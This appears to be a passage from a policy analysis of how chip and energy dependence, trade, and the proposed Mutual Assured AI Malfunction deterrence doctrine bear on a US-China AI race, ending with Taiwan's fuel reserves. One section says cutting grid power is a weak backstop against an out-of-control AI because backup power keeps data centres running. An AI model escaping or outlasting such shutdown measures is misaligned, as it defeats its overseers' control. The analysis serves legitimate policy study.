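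Conquest would also offer China less than it offered Japan. Japan could hope to capture the oil fields of Southeast Asia and use them. A captured chip factory would still need foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and engineers, so China could not count on restoring its supply by seizing Taiwan. It could, however, deny Taiwan's chips to the United States, whereas Japan had no way to cut off America's oil. The analogy is therefore more useful for understanding how a desperate government might feel than for judging what it could gain by fighting.

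### Reasons for doubt

Fearon, whose model underlies most of these arguments, doubts that AI will make them apply. In his paper for the 2025 collection, he argues that even a brilliant AI weapon design must go through factories, budgets, training and thousands of small decisions before it changes a battle. Compute may therefore turn into military power slowly. If a developer has a fifth less compute for six months, its country's chance of winning a war may barely change, and a shift that small is easy to offset with concessions.

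Supporters of this view argue that AI might speed up its own development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. A short interruption could then grow into a long delay. The central disagreement is over how quickly compute becomes strategic power, and no past case settles it.

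Leaders may also fail to notice the shift. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An energy shock is easier to see than a better algorithm, because tankers stop arriving and cities lose power, but outsiders still can't tell which training runs a company has paused or whether it moved them abroad. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, treats intelligence about a rival's progress as too unreliable to justify a war.

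Poor information can also make governments fear a shift that isn't happening. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues add that two governments could misjudge the balance of power in opposite directions, so that both expect to win. China's leaders might instead decide that attacking is pointless. Mueller suggests that they could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use.

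The strongest objection is that nuclear weapons can protect a state from much stronger rivals. Fearon points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven economic boom would not let the United States or China conquer the other. He also doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable, since thousands of untested steps would all have to work. If a nuclear state can always avoid the worst peace terms by threatening to escalate, it has less reason to fear the terms it will have to accept later.

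The worked example misses this because the costs of war cancel out. In Powell's model a war permanently destroys a share d of the prize, and states that care enough about the future fight when

D × (1 − d) > d

The shift has to exceed 11 percentage points if a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. A shift of more than 50 points is impossible for a state that starts with even odds, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than a third of the prize.

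Some historical evidence supports this view. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower, worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States did not attack, even though the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Fearon found that even in 1914, German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength probably did not cause the war by itself, though it made them more willing to risk one.

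Nuclear weapons do much less to deter small attacks. Patell and Guest note that a government that thinks its survival is at stake might accept some risk of nuclear war. That risk might be small, because an attack on a few substations or secret sabotage could slow a rival without obviously starting a war. Mueller is confident that some level of attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but he adds that neither side is likely to know in advance what that level is.

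## The view that shared dependence restrains rivals

Fear of nuclear war may keep great powers from invading each other, but it does much less to prevent smaller attacks. Liberal scholars think the fear of losing trade discourages both. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the idea to Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that commerce softens manners by making peoples depend on each other. Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that this dependence had made war between great powers too costly. Critics have cited the outbreak of that war against the argument ever since.

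### What a war would cost in lost trade

Economists call the consumption that a country would give up by fighting its opportunity cost of war. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, estimated it for a large conventional war between two equally strong states. With Thoenig's figures filled in, the simplified formula is

opportunity cost of war = 8% + 0.461 × R − 0.054 × W

where R is the share of its spending that a country devotes to the rival's goods, and W the share it devotes to goods from everywhere else abroad. The 8% is the average loss of productivity a year after a war. R counts heavily because wars have cut trade between the two sides by about 85%, against 12% for trade with neutral countries. W lowers the cost because neutral countries keep producing normally, and their goods partly replace lost output at home.

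If a country spends 10% of its income on a rival's goods and 10% on other imports, a war with that rival would cost it about 12% of its consumption. If it bought all its imports from other countries instead, the cost would fall to about 7%. Trade with a rival therefore discourages war, but trade with other countries weakens this effect by making war less costly.

War does damage even between countries that don't trade, so it isn't obvious why the added loss of trade should prevent it. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) gives an explanation based on bluffing. The side that would suffer more from war has to make concessions to keep the peace, so each leader pretends that war would hurt their side less than it would. If both understate their losses too much, the talks fail. The talks fail less often when both sides have more to lose.

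A larger loss from war also helps with the commitment problem. In Powell's model, if lost trade raised the share of the prize that a war destroys from 10% to 15%, the shift in power needed to make war worthwhile would rise from 11 points to almost 18. In practice the effect is smaller, because trade between former enemies usually recovers within about ten years.

*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trade reduced conflict between pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Friendly countries trade more, so a direct comparison of trade and conflict is weak evidence that trade prevents conflict. The paper instead uses the spread of air freight, which shortened some routes far more than others. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres and the direct flight under 3,000, whereas Germany and Norway already had a short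 sea crossing. Air freight therefore increased trade between some countries for reasons unrelated to their politics. According to CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries cut their probability of armed conflict by about 30%, and the effect was largest in East and Southeast Asia.

That is good evidence that trade restrains countries on average. It is weaker evidence about an AI race, because few of the disputes in the data had stakes as high as those that some leaders attach to AI. The estimate is also based on trade that air freight made possible, which includes chips but not LNG.

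Chips and gas may restrain rivals more than ordinary goods do, because they are hard to replace. Thoenig assumes that when a foreign good becomes 1% more expensive, buyers cut their purchases by about 5%. On that assumption, losing 85% of trade with a rival is like paying 46% more for its goods. If buyers cut their purchases by only 1% for each 1% price rise, the same loss would be like paying nearly seven times the original price.

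### Why seizing oil rarely pays

Instead of buying from a rival, a government might try to take over the source. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, argued that for oil this is almost never worth the effort. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Meierding traced the belief in oil wars to a false assumption, that a country profits as much from foreign oil as from its own. A conqueror faces four costs that a domestic producer does not:

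- Invasion costs: the fighting damages wells, pipelines and other equipment.
- Occupation costs: local people who resist the occupiers can attack the equipment and its staff.
- International costs: other countries impose sanctions or send troops, as they did after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990.
- Investment costs: the foreign oil companies whose money and skills keep many fields producing stay away.

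These losses compound. Suppose the fighting destroys 30% of a field's output, sabotage stops 20% of the rest, and sanctions force the conqueror to sell at a 30% discount. The field then earns 39% of its normal revenue, before subtracting the cost of the conqueror's troops.

Meierding found that leaders launched major campaigns for oil only when they thought their survival depended on it. Her argument is therefore less reassuring in an AI race, because a government that expects its rival's AI to threaten its survival may accept consequences that would otherwise deter it.

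### Fabs and data centres as prizes

Even a desperate government would gain less from capturing a fab than from capturing an oil field, because a fab needs foreign parts and engineers. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, called Taiwan's fabs a "hollow prize", and fighting would probably damage them as well. The fabs also rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML.

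McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, was less sure that the fabs would stay useless, because Chinese engineers had already surprised many people with what they could do on older lithography machines and would probably find a workable solution given time. McCallion's argument is therefore strongest for the first few years after an invasion. Those years may matter most to a government that thinks the AI race will soon be decided.

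McKinney wants an invader to gain nothing. In 2021 he and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying them would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines remotely. McKinney considers this a cleaner way to make the same threat, provided that Taiwan's communications survive the start of an invasion.

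Data centres are a somewhat better prize because their chips are finished and portable. If a conqueror's soldiers reached the chips before the owners wiped or wrecked them, it could ship them home and run them for years. But this would add to its compute only once, and it could expect no replacements from the companies it had robbed.

Meierding's reasoning applies to attacks meant to gain something, not to attacks meant only to deprive a rival. A fab's fragility makes it less worth seizing, but also easier to disable.

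### The silicon shield

The best-known claim that chips prevent war concerns Taiwan, which made about 60% of the world's semiconductors and 90% of the most advanced ones in 2024, according to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*. Asia Times attributes the term "silicon shield" to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison, who argued that the United States would defend Taiwan's technology exports as it had defended Kuwait's oil in 1991. A later version is that China won't attack because its own economy needs the chips.

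A column in the Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth. The United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, long before the island made advanced chips. Washington therefore has other reasons to defend Taiwan, but the chips could still add to them. McKinney makes a similar point about Beijing, whose claim to Taiwan also predates the chip industry. China has held back for 75 years because the losses from an invasion would have outweighed the gains, and chips are now part of that calculation.

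Losing access to Taiwanese chips may be a small part of Beijing's decision about going to war. McCallion thinks Beijing would accept enormous economic losses if it believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good. American export controls have also made the loss of chips smaller. As McKinney points out, the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it loses when a war cuts off the rest.

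In an AI race, the controls could even reverse the shield's effect on China. Suppose American companies add 100 units of compute a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, while Chinese companies add 30, 6 of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American companies would add 10 units a year and Chinese companies 24. Chinese leaders would still fear American retaliation and damage to the rest of their economy, but fear of falling behind in AI would no longer deter them.

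Taiwan is tying its chip industry more closely to the United States. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that such investment could reinforce the shield by aligning the two countries' interests. But each advanced fab that opens in Arizona also makes American companies slightly less dependent on the fabs in Taiwan.

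### Who depends on whom

The United States, China and Taiwan buy things from each other that AI computing needs, but a cutoff would hurt some of them sooner than others.

| Supplier | Buyer | Goods | First effect of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Taiwan | LNG and crude oil | Taiwan has to find other gas within weeks |
| Taiwan | United States | Most leading-edge chips | Compute flow falls, but installed chips keep running |
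| China | United States | Batteries, transformers, refined minerals | New data centres and power projects take longer |
| United States and allies | China | Chipmaking machines, some AI chips | Chinese fabs expand more slowly |
| Taiwan | China | Chips for electronics makers | Factories run short of components |

The war in the Gulf has made Taiwan rely more on American fuel. In 2024, Taiwan bought nearly 70% of its crude oil from the Middle East. Within two months of the war's outbreak, about 60% was coming from the United States, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Gas matters more than oil for Taiwan's chip fabs because it generates about half of the island's electricity. American LNG met about 10% of Taiwan's needs in 2025, and the government wants to raise this to 25% by 2029.

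These purchases give the United States and Taiwan a stronger interest in each other, but they don't make China depend on either. A Chinese blockade could stop American tankers as easily as Qatari ones. American gas would restrain Beijing mainly if the US Navy escorted the tankers, because stopping them would then risk a clash. China has also tried to exploit Taiwan's weakness, claiming during the 2026 crisis that it could guarantee the island's energy security if Taiwan gave up its sovereignty.

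The direct ties between the United States and China are more balanced. Each sells the other goods that would take years to replace, and neither could shut down the other's existing data centres by withholding those goods. A cutoff would mostly slow growth. This would give both sides time to negotiate, but it also makes the threat less frightening.

### Unequal dependence

Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) why unequal dependence may produce obedience. Eichengreen summarises Hirschman's "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself. If two countries each gain 20 from their trade, and their economies are 100 and 1,000, ending it would cost the smaller country 20% of its income and the larger one 2%. The larger can therefore threaten to stop trading, and the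 smaller has good reason to give way.

Thoenig's model implies the same, since the side that would lose more from a war makes concessions to avoid it. Thoenig estimates that in 2018 Ukraine would have had to concede the equivalent of 1% of its consumption to avoid a large war with Russia. But dependence does not guarantee peace. In 2012 Ukraine sent about 26% of its exports to Russia and got about 32% of its imports from there, and Russia seized Crimea two years later.

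Economists have begun to measure this kind of leverage. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes work by Ernest Liu and David Yang, who found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Mayer and colleagues found that in the mid-1990s China in effect made concessions to the United States worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace, and that by 2015 it made none. Both studies cover trade in general, but in advanced chips the United States still has more leverage than China.

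*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how the United States can have an advantage in chips without making them itself. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the system that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut an enemy out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The United States used the chokepoint effect when it pressed SWIFT, the messaging service that connects the world's banks, to cut off Iranian banks. In chips, the hubs are companies like TSMC and ASML, and Washington can influence whom they supply because they rely on American technology.

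Farrell and Newman thought oil was harder to use in this way because the market has many sellers and no single point of control. The Hormuz crisis fits this fairly well, since it cut LNG shipments more deeply than oil shipments.

Mutual dependence can make a large war less likely while giving governments more ways to hurt each other without one. Losing access to chips or gas does much the same damage to an AI developer whether the cause is a missile or an export ban.

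### Building alternatives

Using this leverage tends to weaken it. Farrell and Newman observed that after Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018, Beijing seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips and its need to make its own. More recently, Iran gained leverage by threatening the strait, but this also led its neighbours' customers to buy elsewhere, as Taiwan did in 2026 when it quickly switched from Middle Eastern to American crude.

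The same thing happened in the American Civil War, when the Confederacy withheld its cotton to make Britain and France intervene. They stayed out, and British mills bought more cotton from India and Egypt. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) notes that Taiwan, unlike the Confederacy, isn't withholding anything. Its customers have less reason to abandon it quickly, but Taiwan also has less control over the pace.

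A state that knows its leverage will fade with use has a reason to save it for emergencies, which makes trade safer for everyone. But a rival that has built alternatives also has less to lose from a war. Mayer and colleagues call this the fragmentation paradox. In their model, the United States would gain most in peacetime from a 13% tariff on Chinese goods, because a large buyer can push down its suppliers' prices. The best tariff falls to 8% once they account for the greater risk of war. It returns to 13% only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60%.

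The time needed to replace a supply also matters. Taiwan replaced most of its Middle Eastern crude within weeks because other countries had oil to sell. TSMC has no equivalent substitute, and China was still trying to match its most advanced chips eight years after the ZTE ban. Copeland's theory implies that the years before a country can replace a threatened supply are the most dangerous.

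## The view that mutual vulnerability to sabotage keeps the peace

Two rivals that had stopped trading with each other could still damage each other's data centres and power supplies. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this ability could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

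### How the threat would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence to disable the rival's project. They reason that the rival may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and that the AI itself may endanger everyone if the rival loses control. A government that foresees this sabotage has less reason to pursue superintelligence.

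In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage, which they call intelligence recursion. This is AI research that AI systems carry out without people, and it could turn a small lead into a large one. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. People would also supervise very little of this research at a time when losing control would be especially dangerous.

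In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis describes how a threatened state would escalate, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the target a chance to back down. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, includes the energy infrastructure that training needs among the possible targets of a strike.

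MAIM also requires both sides to keep their projects exposed. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments would allow inspections, so that a rival could tell a recursion from an ordinary commercial service, and would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others suspected them of preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because states already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks. They expect the threat of sabotage to push reluctant governments towards inspections later.

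### What power supplies reveal

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while rivals can find each other's projects and damage them. A project's need for large amounts of power makes both easier. A million H100 chips with their servers would use about 0.9 gigawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A developer can't easily hide the power lines, turbines and cooling equipment that such a site needs. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground.

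Electricity use is a crude measure of AI progress. It shows roughly how much computing a site can do, but a data centre answering customers' questions may use as much power as one where AI systems are developing better AI. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks intelligence agencies should track energy but warns that better algorithms can matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, so satellite pictures of power plants would not have predicted it.

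Cutting off a data centre's electricity is also difficult. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether the US government could stop an out-of-control AI this way. They judged cutting grid power a weak backstop, partly because backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connections. A foreign government wouldn't need an American court's permission, but backup generators would still be an obstacle.

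On-site power would weaken the threat further, because an attacker would have to interrupt the site's fuel or damage a plant beside the data centre, which is a more open act of war. A site with its own solar panels and batteries has no fuel supply to interrupt.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to worries about hardening by arguing that it takes time and effort, which a developer in a race can't easily spare. This argument is weaker for electricity than for underground buildings or better computer security. Newkirk and colleagues found that on-site solar power could often be ready sooner than a grid connection, so a company may make itself harder to sabotage simply by building quickly.

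### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that a threat of sabotage would make a government stop. A government that halts its project loses it, and a government whose rival destroys the project also loses it, so the threat may add little to the cost of racing. The point is easier to see in a simple calculation. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the gain from completing it, and L whatever the racing state loses in an attack beyond the project itself. Halting gives zero. Racing is then the better choice when

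(1 − s) × G > s × L

If L is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. To deter racing, sabotage must succeed more than 80% of the time if L is a quarter of G, and more than half the time if L equals G.

Abecassis thinks s is low, because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never halted them. A blackout would also delay a project without ending it, since the chips start working again when the power returns.

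The alternative is to raise L by threatening more than the AI project, such as the rival's wider economy. MIRI classes this as deterrence by punishment, whereas sabotage of the project alone is deterrence by denial. Punishment is a stronger threat, but it is more likely to start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. Such a state would have to spend money on protection. It might choose less dangerous methods if its rival reserved the harshest threats for recursion, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These are real benefits, but they only make the race slower and better understood. A government that has escalated several times without success must still choose between a larger attack and giving in.

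The RAND critics also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Much depends on whether other governments come to share this view. Today they treat training a model as ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

An attack also invites retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response,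 yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

That example creates a problem for applying MAIM to electricity. If fear of nuclear retaliation protects the American grid from cyberattack, it also protects the electricity that AI projects draw from the grid. A rival too afraid to attack the grid would have to attack the data centres themselves.

Others doubt that governments would follow through. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very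 quickly.

For the case in which the United States leads, Delaney's review gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that an outcome that depends on several steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely given the one before.

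### Knowing when to act

A state that relies on MAIM can miss a real recursion or attack a harmless project by mistake. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. If each side fears that the other will attack by mistake, each has a reason to attack first. The RAND critics called the likely result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

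Recursion, unlike a missile launch, can also begin so gradually that it is hard to recognise, with developers handing a little more of their work to AI agents each month. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, because no single step is large enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely but blame the race itself, which would frighten governments with or without MAIM. They argue that talks and inspections would clarify the red lines over time. Their point about the race is fair, but under MAIM governments would also prepare sabotage in advance, and a government with a plan ready may act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have had time to check.

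Inspections would help most, but Abecassis considers the argument circular because a state needs inspections to know when a threat is justified, and MAIM relies on the threat to obtain inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, but that would widen the conflict.

The speed of a recursion is another difficulty for MAIM. MIRI warns that a recursion might run too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney notes that a very slow recursion would also be a problem, because rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive lead. MAIM therefore applies best when a recursion is slow enough for rivals to interrupt but fast enough that it could otherwise give one developer a decisive lead.

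Abecassis would place the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can observe these more easily. This would delay AI's benefits. A limit on each site's electricity use would work similarly, although a developer could divide its chips among several sites.

### Accidents that look like sabotage

Power failures have many innocent causes, including storms, faulty equipment and human error, and covert sabotage may look just like them. A government whose largest data centre loses power must therefore guess the cause, and its guess will depend heavily on what it already suspects. Suppose that a site has a 5% chance of a serious accidental outage in any month without sabotage, and that sabotage always causes a serious outage.

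| | Calm period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sabotage in a given month | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of an accidental outage in a month without sabotage | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an outage was sabotage | 17% | 83% |

A blackout would probably look like an accident in a calm period but like an attack in a crisis. Engineers can often find the true cause, but this may take weeks, and leaders may not wait if they believe that the race will be decided in that time.

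Wildeford and Delaney list poor attribution among the ways MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. Yet they also expect early attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line. An attack can serve as a warning only if the victim realises it was attacked and knows whose line it crossed. The victim might mistake a real warning for a faulty transformer, and the attacker might then escalate, thinking its rival had ignored the warning.

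A fuel cutoff creates a different uncertainty, because everyone may know who caused it but not why. If China blockaded Taiwan over the island's political status, American developers would lose most of their new chips. Leaders in Washington could not be sure whether China also meant to slow American AI, and the damage would be the same either way. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz gave them less reason to suspect this motive because Iran wasn't a serious contender in the AI race.

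An attack on a data centre's power supply can also harm civilians, which an attack on a training run need not do. A grid that feeds a data centre usually feeds homes and hospitals too, and most homes have no backup generators. An attack on a shared power plant might leave whole towns without power while the data centre kept running. Building data centres far from cities does not solve this if they share a grid. Separate on-site power would spare civilians if a rival attacked the project's electricity, but it would also make the project harder to stop by blackout.

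Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that during the 2026 war, an Iranian spokesman threatened to attack AI infrastructure in the Gulf if the United States bombed Iran's power plants. Such threats could spread a conflict over electricity to AI infrastructure, even if neither side had been trying to stop the other's AI research.

### Resilience instead of vulnerability

In 2026, two of the original RAND critics proposed alternatives that would make AI projects harder to damage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its own computing. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, in a strategy that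 doesn't try to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates why retaliation matters. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

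V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 when π is 90%, and 9,100 when π is 10%. The model has no equivalent protection in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not retaliate. Waiting is dangerous too, since the loser would share in the disaster if the winner's AI escaped control.

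Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful because MAIM works by stopping a project before anyone wins, not by retaliation. They also warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could seize control. On that view, resilience is enough and the threat of sabotage adds needless danger. If AI that improves itself could instead produce a decisive lead within months, a well-protected project would be what its rivals feared.

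The Gulf strikes don't settle this disagreement, since Iran was not trying to prevent superintelligence. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, judged that the attacks were meant to make investors and governments hesitate and failed to do so. That judgment is at least consistent with the critics' doubts about limited sabotage.

For electricity, it is especially hard to protect data centres from accidental outages while leaving them vulnerable to sabotage. The generators and spare connections that keep a data centre running through a storm also help it withstand an attack, so a government can't ask companies to prepare for storms without making sabotage harder for a rival.

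## How long Taiwan's chip factories could run without imported fuel

An attack on Taiwan's fuel supply would slow AI projects in many countries at once, and the attacker would not have to find or damage any data centres. The four views disagree most about this case, and much depends on how many weeks the fabs could keep running.

### Fuel in store

Taiwan generated about 48% of its electricity from gas in 2025, 35% from coal and 13% from renewables. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May of that year. In spring 2026 CSIS put the island's reserves at about 12 days of LNG and 40 days of coal. Taiwan also had 140 days of crude oil, but few of its power plants burn oil. TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, a share that may reach 15% around 2030.

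Other estimates of the gas reserve are lower. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, put it at 8 to 11 days. By comparison, The Asia Business Daily puts reserves at about three weeks for Japan and 30 to 60 days for South Korea. Taiwan's legal minimum rises to 14 days in 2027.

On the CSIS figures, the gas in store would generate about 6 days' worth of the island's total electricity and the coal about 14, or 20 days in all. Renewables would keep supplying 13% of normal use. If Taiwan cut its consumption to a share u of normal, the fuel would last

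days = 20 ÷ (u − 0.13)

The gas would last 23 days at normal consumption, 43 days at 60% of normal and almost four months at 30%. These estimates assume that power plants would ration the gas over the whole period.

Taiwan has 12 days of gas, but CSIS reports that the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a public think tank in Taipei, expects the island to last more than 40 days without imports. That is plausible if Taiwan cuts its consumption by about 40%.

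Domino Theory's *How long Taiwan can keep its lights on* describes a longer estimate by Chia-Wei Chao of the Taiwan Climate Action Network. Chao projects that by 2027, stored gas and coal plus a year of renewable power would provide about 90 terawatt-hours, a third of Taiwan's annual use. Chao thinks demand could fall by 70% in a wartime blockade, so the island could get through about a year. But the projection includes 70 terawatt-hours of renewable power, and renewables produced only about 40 in 2025. TSMC also uses 25 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the projected supply. Chao's estimate is a better guide to how long households and hospitals could manage than to how long fabs could run.

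### Who would lose power first

Taiwan's advanced fabs are concentrated in the south, while most household and office electricity use is in the north. When chip plants had priority in past shortages, the power cuts therefore fell on the north and centre, according to The Asia Business Daily.

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2025) set out a more detailed rationing order for a series of blockade wargames at CSIS. They assumed Taiwan would protect railways, farming and chip production and sacrifice steel and construction early.

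| Electricity available | Chip and electronics factories | Other industry |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of normal | Protected | Steel and minerals cut by 27% |
| 60% | Protected | Most factories run at about 60% of capacity |
| 40% | Lose 44% of their electricity | Iron production falls to 7% of normal |
| 20% | Lose 92% of their electricity | All manufacturing stops |

The researchers assumed this order, and a real government might protect households sooner. Electronics manufacturing uses nearly a quarter of Taiwan's electricity (Li 2026, *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*). If total consumption had to fall by 40% and electronics factories kept their full supply, everyone else would lose more than half of theirs. In a report that Fox News covered, Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery expect an energy quarantine to force a choice between hospitals and chipmakers.

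### Replacing Qatar's gas in 2026

The war in the Gulf cut Taiwan off from Qatar, its largest gas supplier. Qatar provided about a third of the island's LNG in 2025, enough to generate 16% of its electricity. Iranian strikes on Ras Laffan also destroyed 17% of Qatar's export capacity. Simorre reports that repairs will take three to five years, so reopening the Strait of Hormuz could not restore the full supply.

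CPC, the state company that imports Taiwan's LNG, bought American and Australian cargoes instead, some of which had been heading for Japan and South Korea. Those two countries reportedly helped arrange the swaps, since they too want the fabs to keep running. The government also asked a coal plant at Mailiao to generate more power, but did not ask the public to use less.

Li warned in March that the summer would be harder, because July demand can be 40% above February's. But the domestic supply was still stable in late July, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). There is no sign that any fab lost power for lack of fuel. TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen "no significant impact at this stage", and its record October sales also suggest little disruption. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council told Domino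 Theory that the shortage was "more financial than physical".

Taipower, the state electricity utility, expected to spend over NT$120 billion (US$3.77 billion) more on fuel in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). The government froze electricity prices through December and sought NT$71.1 billion in public money to cover part of the cost (Liu, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*, 2026). It had already proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment (Eco-Business, *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*).

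TSMC's 9% share of Taipower's extra fuel bill would be about $340 million, less than 0.4% of its 2024 revenue. Simorre questions whether it is fair to leave this cost to taxpayers, but the government could afford it. In China Russia Report's *Taiwan's LNG security amid the Iran war*, Webster puts central government debt at 23% of GDP in 2025.

### A Chinese quarantine or blockade

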